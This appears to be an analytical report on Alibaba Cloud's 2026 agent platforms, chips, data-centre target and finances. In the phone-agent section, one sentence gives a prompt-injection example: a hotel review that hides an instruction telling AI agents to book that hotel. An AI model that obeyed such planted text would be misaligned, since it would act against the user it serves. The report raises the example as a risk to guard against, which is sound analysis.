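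| Smart Fusion | Chooses models for a task and combines them | International businesses | Launched on 23 September |
| Smart Video | Makes videos up to an hour long | Short-drama studios and advertisers | Launched on 23 September |
| Qwen Intelligence | Supplies models and agents for phones | Phone makers | Launched at the conference |

"Launched" may mean that a product is on full sale or only in preview. Some of what was presented at the conference was not new. 北京商报 lists Agent Studio among the announcements of 22 September, but Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud's Ambition Is Not Agent Builder* (2026) dates its launch to 14 August. AgentCore also overlaps heavily with AgentRun, which Alibaba released in December 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *AgentRun* documentation already lists isolated environments, tool calls, monitoring and permissions.

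On 2 December Alibaba Cloud upgraded AgentCore to trace a task across several agents and show where the task uses time and tokens. The company also launched Context Lake, which lets agents share company data, and software that connects agents to a development team's existing systems. IT之家's *阿里云升级AgentCore并推出多款新工具，每单交付耗时降低约75%* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that this software cuts delivery time per job by about 75%. Zhou Qi of Alibaba Cloud said a typical new feature takes 20 days, of which coding takes only two. Even instant coding would save just 10% of that time, so most of a 75% cut would have to come from faster planning, testing and handovers.

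### One task from request to result

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay 200 supplier invoices. On a platform like AgentCore, the task might run as follows:

1. The model writes a plan: fetch the invoices and orders, compare them, then prepare the payments.
2. The harness requests the documents from the accounting system through a gateway, which checks that the agent may read them.
3. The model writes a short program to compare amounts. The harness runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can't damage the company's other systems.
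4. The harness saves the results and a record of the steps completed.
5. Another program checks the totals, and the model looks into the seven invoices that don't match their orders.
6. The agent asks an employee to approve the other 193 payments and decide what to do about the seven.

The saved record matters most when something breaks. If a server fails after the 150th payment, the agent should resume at the 151st. 钛媒体's *Agentic Cloud，阿里云如何接住模型之后的生意* warns that an agent that loses its record may repeat completed work, in this case paying suppliers twice. Saving after every payment doesn't fully solve this, because the server could fail between the payment and the save. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number so the bank can reject duplicates.

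Several agents can work together on larger jobs. *从个人生产力到企业生产力，阿里云发布企业级 Agent 平台 AgentCore*, an article by Alibaba Cloud's own team (阿里云云原生), describes agents acting as product manager, developer, tester and operator to build a web application. A lead agent divides the work and collects the results, while people set the goal, confirm important steps and take over if something goes wrong.

### How an agent works a phone app

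Alibaba sells Qwen Intelligence to phone makers, which can use the whole system or only parts of it. According to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*, Honor is the first partner, and its Magic9 series and Robot Phone are the first devices.

The system has one agent for planning, one for operating apps and one for creating images. 智东西's *不造手机，阿里凭什么做AI手机“Agent底座”？* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the phone to arrange a business trip to Shanghai on Monday. The planning agent divides the request into booking a flight and a hotel, adding calendar entries and preparing an itinerary. If the airline cancels the flight, the agent suggests alternatives.

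Steven Hoi, who leads Qwen Intelligence, said in an interview published by 网易, *Qwen Intelligence负责人许主洪：Agent手机的竞争，不只在模型* (2026), that requests on phones are often vague and rarely exceed 20 Chinese characters. The agent has to work out the missing details from other information on the phone, within tighter limits on delay, power and cost than on a PC.

To book the flight, the agent first looks for an interface that the airline's app provides for other software. It might send two cities and a date, and get back a list of flights and prices. This is fast and doesn't depend on the app's layout. But the app's owner has to offer the interface, and may not want to if the app earns money from advertisements that an agent would skip. Mistakes can also go unnoticed, because the app will book a valid flight even if the agent sends the wrong date.

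Without an interface, the agent uses the screen. It takes a screenshot, the model decides where to tap, the phone taps there, and the agent takes another screenshot to see what happened. This works with many more apps, but a pop-up or a redesigned page can lead to a wrong tap. The screenshots may also include private messages, or text that misleads the model. For example, a hotel review could contain a hidden instruction for AI agents to book that hotel.

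Alibaba and Honor report an overall task accuracy of 91.8%, which means about one task in 12 goes wrong. Screen operations take 3.6 seconds, and the longest tasks exceed 100 steps. If every step took that long, a 100-step task would last six minutes. The companies also say that the agent carries 90% of tasks through to the end. Most tasks are probably much shorter than 100 steps, so that rate may not hold for the longest ones. Completing 90% of 100-step tasks would require the agent to get about 99.9% of individual steps right.

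It is also unclear how much Qwen Intelligence contributed to these results. DoNews's *荣耀与阿里加深合作，AI手机是谁的必争之地？* (2026) gives the same figures for the assistant in MagicOS 11, the phone software that Honor presented a week before Alibaba's conference.

### Why agents need different hardware

A chatbot can answer a question with one call to a model, but an agent may need dozens of calls, and the input grows with each one. Suppose a task starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and data, and each call adds 2,000 tokens of tool results and the model's own output. By the 50th call, the input is 103,000 tokens long. If the model processed its entire input from scratch on every call, it would process 2.7 million tokens over the task.

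Operators avoid most of this by storing the intermediate results the model has calculated for earlier tokens. The model then processes only the new tokens, about 103,000 in all, or a twenty-sixth as many as without storage. At 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure that varies widely between models, the stored context takes up about 10 gigabytes of memory by the end. A V900 with nothing else in its memory could hold about 20 contexts of this size.

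These contexts sit idle much of the time while the agent waits for a tool. The operator can move them to the server's cheaper main memory and fetch them back when the tool finishes, which makes the connection between the main processor and the accelerator more important.

The tools that AI agents use, such as compilers, databases and web browsers, mostly run on ordinary processors, which suit work with many small decisions. In the chip design experiment described earlier, Qwen3.8-Max used design software about once every 22 seconds.

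Training agents takes even more of this work, because each practice attempt needs its own sandbox. The Chinese AI company MiniMax trains models by having them edit code, run tests and try again. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports that Alibaba Cloud can start 100,000 sandboxes a minute and keep about a million running. If each sandbox kept one processor core busy, a million would need about 7,800 of Alibaba's current 128-core Yitian 710 processors. If the sandboxes spent 90% of their time waiting for the model, about 780 could be enough.

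### The Yitian processors

Jessie Wu reports that T-Head plans to launch the Yitian 720 and 730 in the third quarter of 2027. The 720 is meant to have faster cores than the 710, fit more of them in the same space, and be more energy-efficient. Faster cores speed up work that can't be split among cores, such as a script in which each line depends on the one before. Extra cores let a server run more sandboxes at once.

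The 730 is the first Yitian processor with a core that T-Head designed itself. Alibaba says it scores up to 40% higher per gigahertz than the 710 on SPECint2017, a set of ordinary programs that includes a compiler and a chess engine. A score per gigahertz measures how much work a core does per clock cycle, so its speed also depends on its clock rate. If the 730 ran at a clock rate 10% below the 710's, its cores would be at most 26% faster. The 710 is also an old baseline. Alibaba presented it in 2021, and a 40% gain over six years is about 6% a year.

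Still, even a moderate gain can matter for agents. The table shows a hypothetical task that spends 20 seconds on the model and 40 on tools. It assumes that the V900 really is three times as fast as the M890 at running the model, and that a 730 core is 40% faster than a 710 core.

| Hardware | Model | Tools | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M890 and Yitian 710 | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s | |
| V900 and Yitian 710 | 6.7 s | 40 s | 46.7 s | 1.3 times |
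| M890 and Yitian 730 | 20 s | 28.6 s | 48.6 s | 1.2 times |
| V900 and Yitian 730 | 6.7 s | 28.6 s | 35.2 s | 1.7 times |

For this task, a 40% faster processor helps almost as much as an accelerator that is three times faster. Neither shortens the time the agent spends waiting for an airline's website or a person's approval.

The later Yitian 750 will connect directly to Zhenwu chips through ICN, the link T-Head uses inside its supernodes. T-Head hasn't given a date or speed for this connection. If it is fast enough, the accelerators could keep idle contexts in the processor's memory and fetch them with little delay. Nvidia has sold processors with a direct link to its accelerators since 2023.

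Alibaba has also presented a processor for agents, the XuanTie C950. Bloomberg Law's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026) reported in March that the chip came from the group's research arm, Damo Academy, and that customers can adapt it to their needs.

### Permissions, budgets and outside checks

AgentCore gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. In the invoice example, the agent could read the accounts and prepare payments but not send them. When an agent uses another system, the gateway replaces its credentials with the ones that system requires and limits the number of calls. A log records who started the task, which tools the agent used and what it changed.

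Budgets matter because a stuck agent quickly becomes expensive. At Qwen4-Max's price of $1.50 per million input tokens, the 50-call task above would cost about $4 if the customer paid full price for all the text at every call. If the agent got stuck and made 400 calls, the task would cost about $240. Eight times as many calls would cost 60 times as much because each call includes a longer history. Discounts for stored text would reduce both figures.

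On phones, Qwen Intelligence refuses illegal or high-risk requests. It asks for confirmation before spending money or deleting data, and returns control to the user for actions that an app's rules require people to take themselves, such as posting a comment.

Alibaba says AgentCore completes over 99% of tasks and blocks over 99% of attempts to exceed an agent's permissions. The launch article doesn't describe the tasks or attempts behind these figures. A 99% block rate would still let ten of every 1,000 unauthorised attempts through, and one could be enough to leak a customer database. Companies therefore still need to limit each agent's access to the data its work requires.

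A healthcare company in the Haier group runs an office assistant, built partly on AgentCore, for about 13,000 employees. 钛媒体 reports that the assistant's task success rate rose by 10 percentage points and its average cost per model call fell by more than 30%. But the company also improved its monitoring and sent simple requests to cheaper models, so these gains can't all be attributed to AgentCore.

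There is little independent evidence of how well the agents work. Alibaba Cloud reports that the research firm Omdia named it one of five leaders among 12 vendors of agent platforms, but this analyst's assessment didn't test how often the agents succeed. Honor's Magic9 phones received one of the first official network-access certifications for "AI agent phones" on 29 September, according to 爱范儿's *荣耀 Magic9 全系列获“首批 AI 智能体手机”入网认证* (2026), but the certification doesn't confirm the companies' success rates. Alibaba has opened four sets of test tasks for phone agents, including one with more than 1,000 scenarios, which should make it easier for others to check its claims. Rivals may reasonably want other tests as well, since Alibaba chose the tasks.

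### Rival products

Alibaba's platform for businesses resembles those of its American rivals. Amazon uses the same name, Bedrock AgentCore, and Microsoft sells Foundry Agent Service. In China, Tencent Cloud's Agent Development Platform 4.0 can create agents that write and run code in a cloud sandbox, according to a company release carried by AAP. Alibaba's office assistant, Qianwen Office, has been in public testing since August and competes with ByteDance's Doubao Office and Tencent's WorkBuddy.

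In October, Alibaba was also testing Qianwen Go, a personal agent that competes with Meta's Muse. In a story that spread among Chinese users, someone asked it to negotiate compensation over a flight. It looked up the order, checked the flight's status and contacted customer service, which had offered only a voucher but eventually paid 70 yuan (about $10) in cash.

Alibaba has less control over phones than its American competitors do. Apple designs both its phones and their software, and Google builds its Gemini models into Android. Alibaba has to persuade each phone maker separately. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter* reports that phone makers want to keep control of user data and of what makes their products different. Executives from Oppo and Vivo joined Hoi on stage at the conference, but Honor was the only phone maker Alibaba named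 as a customer.

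## The 20-gigawatt target and how Alibaba will pay for it

Eight weeks after setting the target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, Wu said Alibaba might lower it. The company already spends more cash than its businesses bring in, and Wu expects this to continue until the second half of 2028.

### What a gigawatt measures

A data centre's capacity is the most power it can draw at any moment. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If 20 gigawatts of data centres ran at full power for a year, they would use 175 terawatt-hours, or about 1.7% of the electricity China used in 2025. Actual use would be lower, because data centres rarely run at full power all year.

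Cloud companies quote capacity in gigawatts because the power supply limits how many computers a site can run. But gigawatts are only a rough guide to computing capacity, because newer chips may do more work per watt.

Alibaba also hasn't said whether its target covers all the power a site uses or only the power used by the computers. If cooling and electrical losses add 30% to what the computers use, a total of 20 gigawatts leaves about 15.4 gigawatts for the computers.

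### How the target compares with the 2025 goal and with rivals

At the 2025 conference, Wu said Alibaba Cloud planned for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, TechNode reported. He also predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world market, which helps explain why he wants to build so much.

If the 2025 and 2026 goals describe the same plan, a tenfold rise to 20 gigawatts would mean Alibaba Cloud had about 2 gigawatts of capacity in 2022. But energy use can grow faster than capacity. If the sites ran at 40% of full power in 2022 and run at 80% in 2032, a fivefold rise in capacity would produce a tenfold rise in energy use, and the 2022 figure would be 4 gigawatts. So it is unclear whether Alibaba raised its target in 2026 or restated it in a different unit.

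Reports of the target don't give Alibaba Cloud's present capacity either. Growing from 2 gigawatts in 2022 to 20 in 2032 takes 26% a year, and at that pace the company would have about 5 gigawatts in 2026. It would then have to add 15 more by 2032, an average of 2.5 a year.

Amazon was building faster than that in 2025, when it said it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in mid-2026 and wants to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to Associated Press figures in ChinaTechNews. On the steady path above, Alibaba Cloud would have 6.3 gigawatts in 2027, some of it running ordinary cloud services. SpaceX's 10 gigawatts is only a goal, and an extreme one, since it requires a sevenfold increase in about 18 months.

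The property firm Cushman and Wakefield counts 37.7 gigawatts of data centres under construction in the United States. That is nearly twice Alibaba's target for 2032, though the US capacity is shared among many companies.

### How many chips 20 gigawatts could run

T-Head hasn't published the V900's power draw, so any estimate of the number of chips has to assume a figure. Large AI chips commonly draw between 700 and 1,400 watts. Suppose a V900 draws 1,000 watts, and its share of the server's other parts and the network draws another 300. If cooling and losses add 30%, each chip needs about 1.7 kilowatts. A reasonable range is 1.5 to 2 kilowatts.

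The full cluster of 500,000 chips would then need 0.75 to 1 gigawatt, at most a twentieth of the target. The next table shows how many V900s Alibaba could power, depending on how much of the 20 gigawatts it uses for AI chips.

| Share of capacity used for AI chips | At 1.5 kilowatts per chip | At 2 kilowatts per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.3 million | 10 million |
| 50% | 6.7 million | 5 million |
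| 25% | 3.3 million | 2.5 million |

The first row is unrealistic because Alibaba Cloud also runs databases, websites, storage and the ordinary processors that agents use. If the 20 gigawatts cover only the computers and not their cooling, every number in the table rises by 30%.

Even 5 million chips would be nine times the number of Zhenwu chips Alibaba had shipped by May 2026. Alibaba would need more than 800,000 a year to reach that total in six years, but by the earlier estimate, Chinese memory makers will leave enough memory for fewer than 160,000 V900s in 2027. Electricity will probably be easier to secure than chips, at least inside China, which added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024.

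### What it could cost

In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of one gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At $50 billion each, 15 new gigawatts would cost $750 billion.

Alibaba should be able to build more cheaply because it pays only to manufacture its own chips, without Nvidia's profit added. If its own chips and networking cost a third of what Nvidia charges, a gigawatt would cost about $27 billion and 15 gigawatts about $400 billion. Alibaba would also spend less on any capacity meant for ordinary computing, which costs less than capacity for AI, and on rented buildings, where the landlord pays for construction.

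Alibaba's capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings, was 118 billion yuan in the six months to September 2026. At that pace it would spend about $210 billion in six years. So either spending has to rise substantially, or much of the 20 gigawatts has to be cheap.

### The spending so far

In 2025 Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure. That is more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. By November 2025 it had spent about 120 billion yuan on this infrastructure over four quarters, according to its *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results*. Management said that month that the 380 billion might be "on the low side", according to MarketBeat's (2025) automated summary of the earnings call.

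That warning has proved justified. In the April–June and July–September quarters of 2025 and 2026, a third of the three-year period, capital spending totalled about 188 billion yuan, equal to about half of the 380 billion. Some of it went to other parts of the group, but Alibaba is still likely to pass 380 billion well before the three years are up.

The table shows the group's cash position in 2026, in billions of yuan. Free cash flow is roughly the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending.

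| Quarter | Capital spending | Free cash flow | AI cloud and compute revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Less than 34 | −17.3 | |
| April–June | 67.7 | −44.7 | 48.4 |
| July–September | 50.5 | −34.5 | 61.0 |

The first figure for capital spending is derived from KrASIA's *Alibaba's cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill*, which reports that spending more than doubled in the next quarter. Spending in July–September was 60% higher than a year before, but the computing power Alibaba added may not have grown as much. Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) lists the company's reasons for the increase, which include more expensive chip components, a larger number of ordinary processors for agents, and the timing of purchases. If prices rose by 20%, for example, 60% more money would buy only 33% more equipment.

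### Why profit is a poor guide

Alibaba's net profit fell 75% in the April–June quarter, to 10.4 billion yuan. Some reports give 76%, which is the fall in net profit attributable to ordinary shareholders (TechNode, *Alibaba's AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%*, 2026). Alibaba's heavy spending, which ChinaTechNews links to the fall, explains only part of it.

Capital spending reduces profit gradually. If a company buys servers for 60 billion yuan and expects them to last five years, it deducts 12 billion a year, or 3 billion a quarter. In its results filing, Alibaba attributes the fall in profit to lower operating profit, smaller gains from selling investments, and smaller gains in the market value of the shares it holds in other companies. AI did play a part, since Alibaba attributes most of a 30% fall in adjusted EBITA, its own measure of operating profit, to investment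 in technology.

In the next quarter net profit more than tripled from a year earlier, to 64.4 billion yuan. This figure was no more informative, because it included 73.3 billion of interest and investment gains, according to 凤凰网. Without such items, profit was 19.9 billion. That was 92% more than a year earlier but a quarter below the 26.6 billion that analysts had forecast, according to Securities Times.

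Alibaba's AI cloud and compute revenue rose 53% in July–September to nearly 61 billion yuan, and revenue from customers outside the group rose 64%. The division's adjusted EBITA more than doubled to 8.8 billion yuan, a margin of 14.5%.

But some of that revenue comes from Alibaba's own AI lab, which pays the cloud division for training and inference. The division that contains the lab and the Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Together, the two divisions lost about 1.7 billion. The combined figure is a better measure of Alibaba's AI effort because it doesn't depend on what one division charges the other.

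### Who pays in the meantime

Most of the money comes from Alibaba's e-commerce group, which had adjusted EBITA of 38.9 billion yuan in July–September, more than three times the figure a year before, mainly because it lost less on fast delivery. Those earnings may not keep growing. Advertising fees and commissions from merchants in China fell 5%, though they would have risen 1% without a change in how Alibaba accounts for merchant subsidies.

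In August 2026 Alibaba also raised HK$80 billion (about $10.2 billion) by selling new shares and said it would put all the proceeds into AI. That would cover about four months of capital spending at the July–September rate. 凤凰网 calculated that the average number of shares in July–September was 3.1% higher than a year earlier, so each existing share now represents a slightly smaller part of the company.

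Alibaba had 487.9 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, 13 billion more than in June. The share sale brought in about 68 billion, so without it the total would have fallen by roughly 55 billion.

According to 饶, Wu said on the November earnings call that investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports him saying that Alibaba is already moving past the heaviest period. This is probably a translation error, since 饶, 凤凰网 and TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* all give the later dates.

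If the outflow stayed at 34.5 billion yuan a quarter until June 2028, it would use up about 240 billion yuan, or half of Alibaba's reserves. If it doubled from the start of 2027, it would use up almost 450 billion. Alibaba could borrow or sell more shares long before the reserves ran out, but if the outflow doubled, the plan would depend on investors being willing to put in more money.

### The promised returns

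Alibaba has made three predictions about the return on this spending, and one has already come true. Executives expected revenue from AI products to reach an annual rate of $10 billion in the July–September quarter. Actual revenue was 17.9 billion yuan for the quarter, or about $10.7 billion a year.

Wu also wants Alibaba Cloud's annual revenue from outside customers to exceed $100 billion by 2030, with a 20% profit margin, and he kept this target in November. AI cloud and compute revenue runs at about $36 billion a year, including payments from the rest of Alibaba. If two thirds of that came from outside customers, their spending would have to grow about 42% a year for four years to reach the target. That is slower than the latest quarter's 64% growth, but Wu now expects the cloud business as a whole to grow only 30% to 45% next year.

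Wu says that Alibaba can recover its investment in AI computing within three years. This third claim is the hardest to check because Alibaba hasn't published the figures behind it, such as how busy it expects the chips to be or how fast it expects prices to fall. If Wu is right, a server that runs for five years would be a very good investment, but one that is obsolete after three would only break even. Management still called the link between spending and revenue hard to quantify in November 2025, according to MarketBeat's summary.

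Citigroup thinks 20 gigawatts could bring the cloud division more than $160 billion of revenue from outside customers, Bloomberg reported. That is roughly $8 billion per gigawatt each year, or $24 billion over three years, which would not cover the $27 billion cost of the cheaper gigawatt described above, even before running costs.

The two claims can still both be true if Alibaba keeps much of the capacity for itself. If outside customers used only half, they would pay $16 billion per gigawatt each year for their share, or $48 billion in three years. Running costs could then take up to 44% of revenue without breaking Wu's promise. Electricity would be a small part of those costs, since a gigawatt running all year at 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour costs about $650 million. But Alibaba would have to recover the cost of the other half through Qwen and its own services, which currently lose money.

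Citigroup's estimate of what the target is worth also depends on Alibaba reaching 20 gigawatts and finding customers for that capacity.

### Shortages, and a target under review

When Wu announced the target, he said the main limit was the worldwide shortage of data centre parts and that "the industry's mid-to-long-term demand far outpaces our supply capabilities", according to the Reuters report in Dunya News. The growth in outside revenue supports his claim about demand. However, a shortage can make demand look higher than it is, because customers who fear getting too few chips may order more than they need.

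By 19 November, the new US rule on rented chips had made supply more uncertain. According to TMTPost, Wu said that computing policies had changed greatly in every region. He said Alibaba's first assessment was that its target of more than 20 gigawatts might come down, along with capital spending, but he gave no new figure.

A lower target would suggest problems with chips more than weak demand, since Wu said on the same call that demand still exceeded supply. He plans to spend more on Chinese chips and their supply chain instead. After 2027, he expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips. T-Head's best chips will go first to Alibaba's own models and its closest partners, and Alibaba will buy other chips, including Chinese ones, for inference.

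Wu expects cloud growth to return to more than 50% in 2028 as Chinese supply increases. In 2027, Alibaba will have fewer foreign chips, and T-Head's next generation won't yet be available in large numbers. Wu also expects the shift to Alibaba's own chips to raise profit margins, because they cost the company less than those it buys. This depends on T-Head getting enough chips made, which the foundry and memory shortages make doubtful.

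### How investors reacted

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 5.1% on 22 September, to their highest in a month. Tencent's shares rose more than 7% the same day, although the announcements were Alibaba's, so the new chip and the 20-gigawatt target may not explain Alibaba's gain.

Analysts usually estimate the effect of news on a share price by subtracting the gain the share would have made anyway, judging by similar shares. Compared with Tencent alone, Alibaba did about two percentage points worse than expected. But one company is a poor benchmark. Tencent may have had good news of its own, or investors may have taken Wu's remarks on demand as good news for all Chinese cloud companies. The state visit to Washington, due to begin the next day, could also have lifted both shares. Alibaba's 5.1% gain is therefore weak evidence that investors liked its plans.

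The gain didn't last. On 19 November, the day of the results, Alibaba's US shares closed at $83.31, just above their lowest price of the year. The Hong Kong and US shares had both fallen about 43% since the end of 2025.

The next morning Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 2.4% to HK$82.45, while an index of Hong Kong technology shares fell 3.9%. Relative to the market, the shares did better after the results, which included a warning about the 20-gigawatt target, than they had after the target was announced. The bank Mizuho raised its price target for the US shares from $200 to $205, about two and a half times the market price. It described the effect of the US rule as a delay that didn't change the case for investing, and argued that scarce computing power could even support Alibaba's prices and margins.
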